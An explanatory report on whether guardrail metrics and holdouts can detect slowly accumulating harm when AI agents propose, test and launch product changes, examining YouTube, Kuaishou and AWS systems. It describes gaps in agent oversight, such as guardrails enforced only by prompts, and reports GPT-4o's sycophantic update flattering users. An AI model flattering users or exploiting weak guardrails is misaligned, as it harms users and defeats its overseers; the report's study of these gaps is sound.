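# Whether guardrail metrics can catch harms from AI agents running autonomous optimization experiments

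## How online experiments work and how harm can build up unseen

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users of a website or app to a changed product or the current one and compares their outcomes. Search engines, shops, streaming services and social networks use these tests to decide which changes to give to everyone. Until recently, people thought of the change, wrote the code, set up the test, read the results and made the decision. AI systems now do some of these steps, and any system that does at least one of them is called an experimentation agent. In *AgentX* (2026), an agent makes the final decision by issuing a verdict of keep, extend or discard.

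Companies have three established methods for detecting harm from an experiment or a long run of experiments: guardrail metrics, holdout groups and surrogate indices. All three predate AI agents. Whether they still work when agents control how fast experiments run depends on some simple statistics and on the kind of harm a company is looking for.

### One experiment, from assignment to launch

In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the ad's text to the title. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on online experiments, uses the case to explain the method. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer noticed how easy it would be to code and tried it on real users. Bing showed some users the long headlines (the treatment group) and others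 the old ones (the control group). In such tests, a returning user normally sees the same version again because the system computes the assignment from a fixed identifier.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. With enough users, the two groups resemble each other in habits, age and everything else, so any difference between them comes either from the change or from chance. Comparisons without random assignment can mislead badly. For example, subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages cancel less often, because heavy users both run into more errors and stay longer.

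Bing logged clicks and revenue in both groups. Within hours, suspiciously high revenue in the treatment group set off an automatic alert. Such a jump usually points to a bug such as double billing, but there was none. Revenue, the main part of the target metric (the measure that the experimenters want to improve), had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Measures of user experience had not fallen significantly, and repeat experiments confirmed the gain. After a result like this, the company launches the change, which means giving it to all users. There is then normally no control group left to compare them with.

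### Estimates, errors and power

The effect estimate is the average outcome in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. It differs from the true effect because users are assigned to groups at random, and a different split would have given a different estimate. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. With *n* users in each group and a metric whose standard deviation (its typical spread from user to user) is σ, the standard error is σ√(2/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many users.

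The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of experiments. When the interval excludes zero, the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Equivalently, a change with no effect would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. Many people misread this as a 5% chance that the finding is false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found this error in books on A/B testing and in the documentation of companies that sell testing software. The actual chance depends on how often the ideas being tested work. They calculate that when one idea in ten succeeds, 22% of the significant improvements are false, even in tests of adequate size.

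Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. The industry standard is 80%, and the number of users this takes follows in a few steps. A result is significant when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest effect that a test can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 standard errors. Writing δ for that effect, setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

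*n* = 16σ²/δ²

users in each group, after rounding 15.7 up to 16. Because δ enters as a square, an effect one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many users.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer apply the formula to a test that a website had published as a great success, with a 337% rise in conversions (the share of visitors who take the desired action). In the control group, 3.7% of visitors converted. Detecting a 10% relative improvement on that rate would have taken 41,642 visitors per group. The test had about 80 per group, which gave it a power of 3%.

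Low statistical power hinders the search for harm at least as much as the search for improvements, although the effect on improvements is usually what gets discussed. A test too small to detect a loss will usually show no significant loss, and a hurried reader takes that to mean there was no harm. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) lists "false confidence about lack of negative effects" among the perils of underpowered tests.

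### The three methods for noticing harm

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen by more than a stated margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives an example from Spotify in which experimenters want people to play more minutes of music, and they make podcast minutes a guardrail so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. Experimenters check a guardrail with a non-inferiority test, which passes only when the data rule out a loss larger than the margin.

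A holdout is a randomly chosen group that a company keeps off new launches for months to measure the combined effect of those launches. According to *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), LinkedIn kept 2% of its members out of every one of the more than 100 experiments in a single initiative. Uber's "universal holdout" does the same for all experiments in one domain of its business.

A surrogate index predicts a long-term outcome from short-term measures, and researchers use it to estimate a change's long-term effect early. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use the example of class size. A researcher who cannot wait to see which pupils finish high school measures the effect of smaller classes on mathematics and reading scores, then weights the two effects by how strongly each score predicts graduation in other data. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson,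 Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe the standard case for an online platform, which is to predict daily use over six months from seven days of clicks, comments and return visits.

### How many experiments, and how long

Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. They drew their figures from published evidence and a one-day workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Booking.com has reported over 25,000 experiments a year, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta "hundreds of thousands". At Uber, more than 1,000 are running at any given time. The hours of human analysts have limited these totals, but that limit is now weakening. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) found that at Meta,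 each further comparison takes almost no extra effort with an agent.

A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Social networks can sometimes finish in under a week because their users come back daily, while travel sites have to wait for people to book. Thirteen organisations that pooled their experience in 2019 reported that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. But every platform at the workshop cared about outcomes over quarters or years, which its ordinary tests were too short to measure.

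Most experiments do not end in a launch. Kohavi, Tang and Xu estimate that about 10–20% of ideas in heavily optimised products such as Bing and Google improve their target metrics. Even at 10%, a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year could launch a thousand changes or more.

### Three ways harm escapes a short test

**Small losses.** Mature products improve in steps of 0.1% to 2%. Bing's relevance team, several hundred people, aims to raise one overall metric by 2% a year, counting the combined effects of everything it launches. Such steps compound. In an example from *Family learning* (2017), 200 changes that each raise engagement by 0.2% together raise it by about 50%. Losses also compound, but they get less attention. A team will rerun a test to confirm a small gain on its target metric, as Bing's does before it takes credit for one. A loss of the same size on a guardrail metric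 looks like noise, so the team has little reason to rerun the test.

Some changes do most of their damage after the test has ended. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect of a social media ranking change on the number of daily users can take around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches about 15% of that size after one week and 28% after two. In an experiment that varied the number of ads on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

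Occasionally an effect even changes direction. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of the terms that reflect content quality, such as those aimed at clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The one-month results would have favored dropping the quality terms. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and that published work overstates them because they make good stories. They were more concerned about effects that keep their direction but change in size, because a tolerable loss can become intolerable.

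Accumulating harm is damage that builds up through many small losses or through effects that appear late, so no single short test shows it clearly. A test with enough users that ran for enough weeks would detect it.

An experiment cannot detect a harm that the company does not measure, however many users it includes or however long it runs. In 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o after good evaluation and A/B test results, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then withdrew the update because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that none of the evaluations the company ran before deployment tracked sycophancy.

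An average can also rise while part of the population loses out. In LinkedIn's holdout comparison, views of jobs and pages went up across the initiative, but a measure of gender representation went down. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* cautions that the pattern could have many causes, including existing differences in society. LinkedIn noticed the drop only because it had built a system to monitor that measure.

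Experiments can also miss harm to people outside the treated group. If a change leads users to send their friends more junk, and some of those friends are in the control group, both groups have a worse time. The difference between them shrinks, so the test understates the damage. This problem is called interference, which occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome and biases the comparison. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), which reports experiments on the video platform Kuaishou, treats it as a routine problem for social products.

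People who do not use the product are in neither group. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used experiments with real incentives to estimate what TikTok and Instagram are worth to college students. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms increased welfare. Once effects on non-users were included, the estimate turned negative. College students are a narrow sample, and the study values whole platforms rather than single changes to them. Still, harm of this kind would not show up in a comparison between two groups of users.

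### A running example

Suppose a product has 100 million users and a guardrail metric whose standard deviation equals its mean. Agents working on another target launch 200 changes, each of which lowers the guardrail metric by 0.02% on average, as could happen when improving the target tends to worsen the guardrail metric. To isolate the effect of small losses, suppose also that each loss is immediate and fully recorded in the metric. After 200 launches, the metric is at 0.9998²⁰⁰, or about 0.961, of its original value, a loss of 3.9%. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year and launches one in ten would reach 200 launches in about ten weeks.

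The largest test the product allows for one of these changes would have 50 million users in each group. The standard error would be √(2/50,000,000) of the mean, or 0.02%, which is the same size as the loss. If the estimate equaled the true effect, its confidence interval would run from a loss of 0.059% to a gain of 0.019%, so the result would not be significant. The test would have about a 17% chance of showing a significant loss. Reaching 80% power would take 16/0.0002², or 400 million, users in each group, and the total of 800 million is eight times the number of people who use the product.

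Real tests are usually smaller, because experiments compete for users. With one million users in each group, the standard error grows to 0.14% of the mean. A test of this size shows a statistically significant loss about 3.5% of the time for the small harmful change and 2.5% of the time for a harmless one, so the result barely helps to tell which kind an agent has launched. In the same test, a single launch that lowered the metric by the full 3.9% would be about 28 standard errors from zero. Real metrics may well be noisier, since measures of engagement tend to have a long tail of very active users.

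## What AI agents are allowed to decide in deployed systems

In the running example, agents launched 200 changes, each causing a loss too small for a test to detect. Whether that could happen in a real company depends on which steps the company gives to agents, and on who or what can still stop a bad change. Meta's agent retrieves, validates and diagnoses results, but Daley and colleagues left the launch decision to the experimenters. A design that Amazon's cloud business published in 2026 can take a change from idea to every user without anyone approving it. Most of the detailed accounts describe systems with a level of autonomy between these two, and concern recommender systems, which choose the videos or products each user sees.

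### YouTube: a guardrail written into the prompt

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that improve the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. Both run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, and share a journal of every configuration tried and its scores.

The Offline Agent works on stored data, starting up every five minutes to propose changes to the ranking model's code, schedule training runs and score the results. It can change the model's structure, how it trains, or its reward, the formula that defines what the model is optimized for. The agent looks for new reward ideas by querying user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then checks how well the retrained model's predictions match an outcome such as long watches. One of its rewards, which added a signal of whether the user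 is actively engaging with content on the site, outperformed the engineers' version. The agent therefore decides part of what counts as success, as well as searching for ways to achieve it.

Once a day, the Online Agent ranks the configurations in the journal and picks the most promising few for live tests. The system then trains those models, assigns real traffic to them and writes the results back into the journal. A configuration that falls out of the top group loses its traffic, which ends its experiment. Engineers only give the Offline Agent an initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

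The guardrail is a line in the Online Agent's prompt, published as "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%" with the metric's real name removed. Wang and colleagues describe no separate program that checks the limit, so enforcement depends heavily on the language model's judgement. Before a new configuration has live results, the agent can only guess whether it will stay within the limit. Once results arrive, the template does not specify whether the 1% applies to the estimate or to the unfavourable end of its confidence interval, as in a non-inferiority test. The Offline Agent's template contains no guardrail.

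The 1% allowance may be a placeholder. If it is typical, it is very loose compared with the effects the system produces. Wang and colleagues list nine improvements on two YouTube surfaces (places in the product where recommendations appear), and the largest gain on the YouTube-wide metric was 0.08%. A change could worsen the guardrail metric by more than ten times that amount and still pass. The running example's loss of 0.02% would use a fiftieth of the allowance.

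The system's main advantage is speed. It runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. On average, its improvements beat 64% of the surface's manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the surface's own metric. Wang and colleagues report that engineering time per experiment fell from between one and ten hours to zero. Since engineers still review the final metrics, either that figure leaves out the review or the review is very brief. This uncertainty matters for supervision because the final review is the only point at which a person is certain to see the results.

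In one project, the agents skipped the offline stage and tuned four settings of the reward entirely through live tests. They found a good combination in two weeks, after engineers had failed for several months, but every candidate they tried, including any harmful ones, went to real users. The agents also tended to propose tiny adjustments, such as moving a setting from 0.1 to 0.11, until engineers told them to balance exploration with refinement. Tiny adjustments usually have tiny effects, which are the hardest to detect.

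### AgentX: guardrails that alert reviewers

In *AgentX* (June 2026), Kuaishou's engineers describe their own chain of agents, which has more human checkpoints than YouTube's system. A Brainstorm Agent writes down the objective, forbidden changes and known guardrails, then generates ideas. Another agent screens the ideas, and a person approves, revises, defers or rejects those that pass. A Developing Agent writes the code for each approved idea and leaves it switched off by default.

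The prompts in the report's appendix give people more control over the loop than its introduction implies by describing it as largely autonomous. A person has to create the experiment ("The agent must not auto-create AB experiments"), and the agent then finds a free slice of traffic and fills in the settings. A whitelist limits which controls it can change. The new settings reach traffic gradually, and only after a person explicitly authorises the rollout. The agent that monitors the running test may not change anything. At the end, an Evaluation Agent gives a verdict of keep, extend or discard.

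Three copies of this loop ran in parallel for three weeks on the main video feed and on local services. They generated 374 ideas, of which 106 passed screening and review, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for launch. The main feed accounted for 361 of the ideas and eight of the 10 that qualified. Together those eight raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561%.

Guardrails removed very few ideas before testing. Nearly two-thirds of the 268 rejected ideas were dropped because another experiment already held the setting they needed. Only 1.2%, about three ideas, fell into a category that combined guardrail risk with weak hypotheses and a likely lack of effect. That figure is probably too low, because the engineers assigned each idea a single reason and gave priority to conflicts over settings. The engineers do not say how many of the 90 changes that failed in live tests failed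 on a guardrail.

In live tests, each line of business sets its own guardrails. An e-commerce experiment is checked mainly against e-commerce metrics, plus a few stability metrics that apply across the company. This prevents vetoes over metrics a team barely affects, but it also means no one has to respond to damage in another line of business until it shows up in a shared metric.

AgentX then combines several objectives into one lifetime-value score instead of letting each guardrail veto a change on its own. The engineers have a sound reason for this, which is that noise sets off false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, a harmless change has about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant loss on at least one. But a combined score also lets a gain on one metric offset a loss on another. If purchases and retention (the share of users who return) have equal weight, a change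 that raises purchases by 0.5% and lowers retention by 0.2% raises the score by 0.3 points, and the score doesn't show the fall in retention. How large a loss a gain can offset depends on the weights, which Kuaishou has not published.

A severe loss blocks the change. A moderate loss that crosses a threshold sends the change to human reviewers, who can allow it as an exception if the gain is large enough, so the tolerated loss grows with the size of the gain. One of the prompts is stricter than this policy. When an experiment covers both of Kuaishou's apps, a guardrail violation on either one blocks a recommendation to keep the change. Anyone auditing such a system should read the prompts as well as the policy, because the agents act on the prompts. The engineers do not report how often reviewers granted exceptions.

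In one case from the report, the alerts worked as intended. The agents tried ranking videos higher when they tended to lead people to share, save or replay them. The first test raised watch time by only 0.021%, and the Evaluation Agent flagged a 0.023% fall in active devices, a 0.032% fall in usage among people aged 18 to 30, and small declines in the variety of content people saw. Any of these could have been noise, but the agent concluded that the change was probably promoting bait along with good videos. The redesigned version applied the boost only above a quality threshold, and watch time rose by 0.071%. The engineers describe the guardrails in this second test as stable but give no figures, so it is unclear whether the declines disappeared.

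Harm from agents could accumulate across many small launches. Each copy of the loop ran about 12 experiments at once, against 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 1.1 launchable results a week, against 0.08. But its weekly gain in app time was only 3.7 times an engineer's because each launch achieved less. The eight main-feed results averaged gains of about 0.07%, while the engineer's figures imply about 0.2% per launch. If side effects shrink along with the gains, agents will replace a few changes whose losses a test might detect with many whose losses it would miss.

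### A follow-up in which people found the problem

*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, September 2026) describes the next version of the part of AgentX that designs ranking models. The paper defines autonomy as continuing research without a new human request for each experiment, within set goals and "human-controlled deployment gates". The agents may change the model but not its input data or the outcomes it has to predict. The platform supplies the evaluation code, so agents cannot improve their own scores by changing it.

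Over about 25 days, 560 of 636 completed experiments beat the existing model in offline tests. That overstates progress, because many experiments started from a version that was already better. In the longest-running setting, only 7 of 77 direct refinements beat every earlier version in their line. The team reports online test results for five models. The gains included 15–20% more advertising spend in a target segment, 0.3–0.8% more watch time and, for one model, 0.5–1% more daily active users.

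One of the agents' models improved its offline score, AUC, from 0.7737 to 0.7789, but Kuaishou's business reviewers, looking at a different measure, then noticed that it predicted more activity online than actually occurred. AUC does not detect this kind of error because it measures only whether a model puts items in the right order, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. Once the agents knew about the problem, they investigated and calculated a correction that reduced the error by about 23% in offline tests.

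### A/B Agent: uncertain losses count for less

Kuaishou has also tested an agent in its e-commerce recommendations. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a system that draws on records of past experiments to propose a ranking strategy, runs it on live traffic, reads the results and chooses the next version. It compares versions using a utility score:

*U* = Σ<sub>core</sub> *w*ρΔ − λ Σ<sub>guard</sub> *w* · max(0, −ρΔ)

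Δ is the observed change in a metric, and *w* is the metric's importance. The first sum covers the core metrics that the strategy is meant to improve, and the second covers the guardrails. The max term counts only guardrail losses, so a gain on one guardrail cannot offset a loss on another. λ sets how heavily those losses weigh. ρ is a confidence weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks noisy results towards zero. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they calculate it.

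Shrinking noisy estimates stops the agent from chasing lucky gains, but it works against safety when applied to guardrails, because uncertain losses count for less. For example, a strategy might have a 2% gain on the core metric at a confidence of 0.9 and a 1% loss on a guardrail, with both weights at 1 and λ at 2. If the loss is certain, the utility is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 and the strategy looks harmful. If the confidence in the same 1% loss is only 0.2, the utility is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 and the strategy looks good. A team could therefore weaken a guardrail by running a smaller test. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in a non-inferiority test, where a noisier estimate makes it harder to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

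The agent tested five strategies in eight days, each on 10% of real traffic with a control group of the same size. The last one raised gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold, by 4.829%. Human experts had reached 2.679% after ten rounds over 14 days. If the two tests were independent, these results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, so the evidence that the agent was faster is stronger than the evidence that it found a better strategy.

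Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the final strategy had positive results on all four guardrails. That is true of the estimates. The confidence intervals give a less comfortable picture, especially next to those of the second strategy:

| Guardrail | Strategy 2 (1 day) | Strategy 5 (2 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | −0.033% (−0.20 to 0.13) | +0.078% (−0.08 to 0.23) |
| Live-stream GMV | −1.136% (−2.51 to 0.24) | +0.812% (−0.43 to 2.05) |
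| Platform GMV | −0.115% (−0.78 to 0.55) | +0.188% (−0.38 to 0.76) |
| Platform orders | −0.086% (−0.41 to 0.24) | +0.288% (−0.01 to 0.59) |

All eight intervals include both gains and losses. With a margin of 0.5% on every guardrail, Strategy 5 would pass a non-inferiority test on all four guardrails, and Strategy 2 would fail on live-stream and platform GMV. With a margin of 0.25%, Strategy 5 would fail on the same two metrics. Jiang and colleagues state no margin, so readers cannot tell whether the final strategy was safe by Kuaishou's own standards. A two-day test also cannot catch an effect that takes weeks to develop.

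Guardrails also apply before a live test, when a panel of language models scores each proposed strategy and the system discards any that break a critical constraint. Jiang and colleagues do not report how well the panel's scores predict live results. They did check a separate language model that scored strategies on the same criteria, and found a correlation of 0.67 between its overall score and online performance. But they grouped the strategies by whether the core metric rose or fell, so this check provides no evidence that such scores can predict guardrail losses.

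People review each strategy before it goes live, but only to intercept "system-level risks". They do not change the strategies or intervene in judgements about their benefits. Their role is narrower than that of reviewers in AgentX, who choose among ideas and decide what to do about moderate guardrail losses. A reviewer looking for a strategy that might crash a service is unlikely to stop one that gradually discourages people from shopping.

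### A commercial loop with automatic launch

Companies without Kuaishou's engineering staff may soon be able to run similar loops. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a reference design that connects its agents to LaunchDarkly, a service that lets companies switch features on and off for chosen groups of users. A team supplies a goal, such as a 10% increase in the rate at which shoppers add items to their carts. On a schedule, an agent proposes a change, has a coding agent write it, puts it through an automated review, merges the code and deploys it. The test covers 10% of traffic, half of which gets the change while the other half serves as the control group. If the change does better than the control, LaunchDarkly expands it to 20%, 30% and 40% of users, and then to everyone.

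The design handles technical failures carefully. The team cannot choose the error rate as its target, so that metric stays independent as a guardrail. If errors or page-loading times get significantly worse during the expansion, LaunchDarkly automatically switches the change off. The server's code limits the agent to one repository, one branch and one application, because a language model could misinterpret such limits in a prompt. The published account of YouTube's guardrail describes no such protection.

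Harms that take longer to appear get almost no attention. The sample instructions suggest stopping a test that has not reached significance after about 30 minutes, and monitoring each stage of the expansion for about an hour. At that pace, a change could go from its first user to all users in under four hours. Errors and loading times can reveal a broken page in that time, but not whether customers regret their purchases or stop coming back.

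AWS tried the loop on a demonstration shop with simulated visitors. To test the rollback, it triggered an artificial spike in errors, and LaunchDarkly reversed the change. On the published dashboard, the error rate was 0.507% in the treatment group and 0.498% in the control group, with about 500 observations in each, a difference of less than a tenth of one error. The demonstration confirms that the rollback works, but it is poor evidence that the rollback responds to real regressions and ignores noise. In the later, successful expansion, the groups had about 850 observations each. By the sample-size formula, groups that small can reliably detect an increase from a 0.5% error rate only if the rate reaches about 1.5%. A busy shop would have far more data, but a small one using the suggested timings might not.

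### Systems that keep agents away from live users

Some designers end the agents' authority at an earlier stage. In *AutoLR* (2026), agents propose and build changes to a recommender system, but their autonomy ends once they have packaged a candidate that passed offline tests. People control the online A/B test and the launch review. Ordinary software, not a language model, calculates the metrics and applies the guardrails, and it can reject the highest-scoring candidate for violating a guardrail. The agents in *RecSys Factory* (2026) act only at set decision points, and each business team's existing A/B testing system remains responsible for the live results.

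Both designs give up some speed, but the agent does not decide whether its own work has passed, and the number of live tests stays within what people can review. Neither design makes small or slow losses easier to detect in the data.

### Who decides, and what remains unreported

The table sets out who or what controls each step.

| System | Proposes | Starts the live test | Reads the results | Can veto | Stops a test | Launches |
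|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Wang and colleagues) | Agent, from an engineer's idea | Agent | Agent daily, engineers at the end | Agent following its prompt; engineers | Agent | Engineers review first; final step not described |
| *AgentX* | Agent, with human approval | A person creates it, the agent configures it | Agent | Automatic block for severe losses; people for moderate ones | Monitoring halts unstable rollouts | Launch review, after the agent's verdict |
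| AgentX follow-up (Yang and colleagues) | Agents, within researchers' goals | People control deployment | Platform code offline, people online | Launch reviewers | Not reported | People |
| A/B Agent (Jiang and colleagues) | Agent | Agent, after a human check for system-level risks | Agent | Language-model panel before the test; people for system-level risks | Agent | Not reported |
| AWS design | Agent, towards a team's goal | Agent | Agent | Automated code review; LaunchDarkly's rollback | Agent during the test, LaunchDarkly during expansion | Automatic |

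Agents propose changes in all five rows of the table and read live results in four. People have kept most of their authority over launches, except in the AWS design. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, or only the metrics the agent was told to collect, can veto a change only for harms that appear in that material.

These studies report little about those harms. Wang and colleagues give neither the length of their live tests nor any guardrail results. A/B Agent's only guardrails are watch time and sales. Yang and colleagues report no guardrail results for their five online tests, although the rise in daily active users is some evidence that people kept coming back. In *EvoRec*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent-built model for seven days at the e-commerce company Alibaba. They reported a 1.85% rise in advertising revenue and a 1.02% rise in the click rate, but no measure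 of what users thought of the extra advertisements they clicked on.

None of these accounts compares users with a holdout group after several months or reports complaints, regretted purchases or compulsive use. The companies may track some of this privately. Kuaishou evidently runs holdouts, because some of AgentX's ideas conflicted with them, and its engineers mention a retention guardrail. YouTube has survey responses and retention data, which Wang and colleagues list among roughly 100 signals that can go into a reward. They present these signals as something for the agent to optimise, and do not separately report how satisfied users were after the launches.

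## Choosing which harms to measure

Guardrails catch only the harms they measure, so someone has to translate possible harms into metrics before anyone works out margins or sample sizes. For each harm, that means asking who could be hurt, what trace it would leave in the data, how soon the trace would appear, and whether an optimiser could improve the metric while the harm grows.

Some teenagers lose sleep because an app keeps them up. In a complaint against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) quotes internal documents that describe activity between midnight and 5 a.m. as a "strong indicator" that young users are getting too little sleep. According to those documents, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active in these hours. An app logs the time of every session, so if it sent notifications later in the evening, any effect on overnight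 use would show up within days.

An optimiser could still cause harm that this metric misses. Some children sign up with a false age, and a child registered as an adult does not count towards the teenage figure. A company can correct for this only if it also measures how many of its users are probably younger than they claim. At a trial in August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected under-13s. Fortune (2026) reported that he contrasted this with Meta's sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts.

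The same questions lead to different metrics for different harms:

| Harm | Who is hurt | Possible metric | How soon it moves | How it could improve while the harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pages | Everyone, especially people with old phones | Average loading time | Minutes | People with the slowest phones give up and drop out of the average |
| Regretted purchases | Shoppers | Share of orders returned | Weeks | The shop makes returns harder |
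| Lost sleep | Teenagers | Activity from midnight to 5 a.m. | Days | More teenagers register as adults |
| Worse search results | People searching | Return visits per user | Weeks | Reminder emails bring people back |
| Flattery that feeds delusions | A small number of vulnerable users | Share of conversations showing distress | Days to months | The chatbot avoids the wording that the detector looks for |

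A metric with an obvious loophole can still be useful if the company pairs it with a second metric that would show if an agent exploited the loophole. For instance, a shop that tracks returns should also track complaints about the returns process, in case the agent reduces returns by making them harder.

### What the metric counts

Some metrics move for reasons unrelated to harm or benefit. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, in which links opened in a new browser tab. The page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the change had not slowed anything down. People in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. People in the treatment group still had the page open in its old tab, so their average no longer included these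 quick reloads. Loading time is usually a guardrail on MSN, so an agent applying it mechanically could have rejected a harmless change.

In another MSN experiment, moving a block of links higher up the page lowered its click rate by 40%. Clicks rose by 74%, but the rate fell because views of the block rose by 200%. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting a ratio's numerator and denominator alongside the ratio.

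The choice of denominator matters just as much when a company measures whether a protection works. In December 2021 Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set Instagram's new break reminders kept them on. SBS reports that only 1 or 2% of accounts had adopted the feature. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption, and said the company later turned the safety features on by default for teenagers. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Georgetown University report based on company data released in litigation, found that often fewer than 2% of minors adopted such tools at Meta and TikTok.

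### Protecting the company and protecting users

Lists of recommended guardrails tend to mix metrics that protect the company with metrics that protect users. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* lists technical performance, such as crashes and delays; use of other parts of the product; revenue; and signs of dissatisfaction, such as uninstalls and calls to customer support. Tracking revenue protects the company, and tracking use of other parts of the product mostly stops one team from taking listeners away from another. Crashes and delays hurt both users and the company, though Spotify's stated reason for watching delays is that users eventually leave. Only the signs of dissatisfaction are mainly about users' experience, and they miss problems that users don't notice.

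One way to sort a list of possible guardrails is to imagine a change that leaves people better off but makes them use the product less, such as a warning before a purchase that most buyers later return. Guardrails on revenue and time spent would count against the warning. The same guardrails would let through a change that makes people worse off but keeps them on the app longer, and might even show an improvement.

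The two kinds of guardrail often give the same result eventually, because badly treated customers leave, but they may not do so before the test ends. Linden (2012), who worked at Amazon, recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests there because they raised short-term revenue. The ads stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting both customer happiness and revenue in the long term.

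Spotify reports that it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect regressions, but the same page later explains that this figure includes experiments whose target metric failed to improve. The figure also doesn't separate losses to users from losses to the business, so it isn't strong evidence that guardrails protect people. Spotify's way of enforcing guardrails is more instructive. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen, and the platform attached the required guardrails to the screen so that no team could leave them out by accident. A company could impose guardrails on agents in the same way, instead of writing them into a prompt.

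### Bing's bug: worse results, more revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. The number of different searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's leaders judged the company's long-term progress by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success on the closest short-term measures.

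People searched more because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they broke the monthly number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

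A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot measure success. Searches per session should usually fall when results improve, because people find what they want sooner, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back. If a change raises searches per session by 11% and lowers sessions per user by 1%, total searches still rise by about 10%, so the warning sign, the drop in sessions per user, is visible only when the two metrics are reported separately. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its main criterion.

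The better metric is harder to use. For several of Bing's key metrics, running a test longer does not make a small drop easier to detect. The confidence interval does not narrow, because each extra day widens the gap between heavy and light users.

Bing's staff investigated partly because the numbers were so strange. A bug with a hundredth of the effect would have raised searches by 0.1% and revenue by 0.3%, which would have looked like an ordinary success in a mature product. An agent with only those two metrics would have recommended launching the change.

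### GPT-4o: users liked the harmful version

Bing's solution was to count how often people came back. In April 2025, OpenAI relied partly on that kind of metric when it decided to launch the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT down to a handful and A/B tested them. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

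According to OpenAI's own account of the failure, the tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all three, so the tests could not have settled whether the update was harmful. The update had also added the same thumbs ratings to the rewards used in training, so a test based on those ratings was not an independent check.

Other safeguards also had gaps. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The expert testers had an opinion about the update but no agreed power to block it. Each change in the update, including better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

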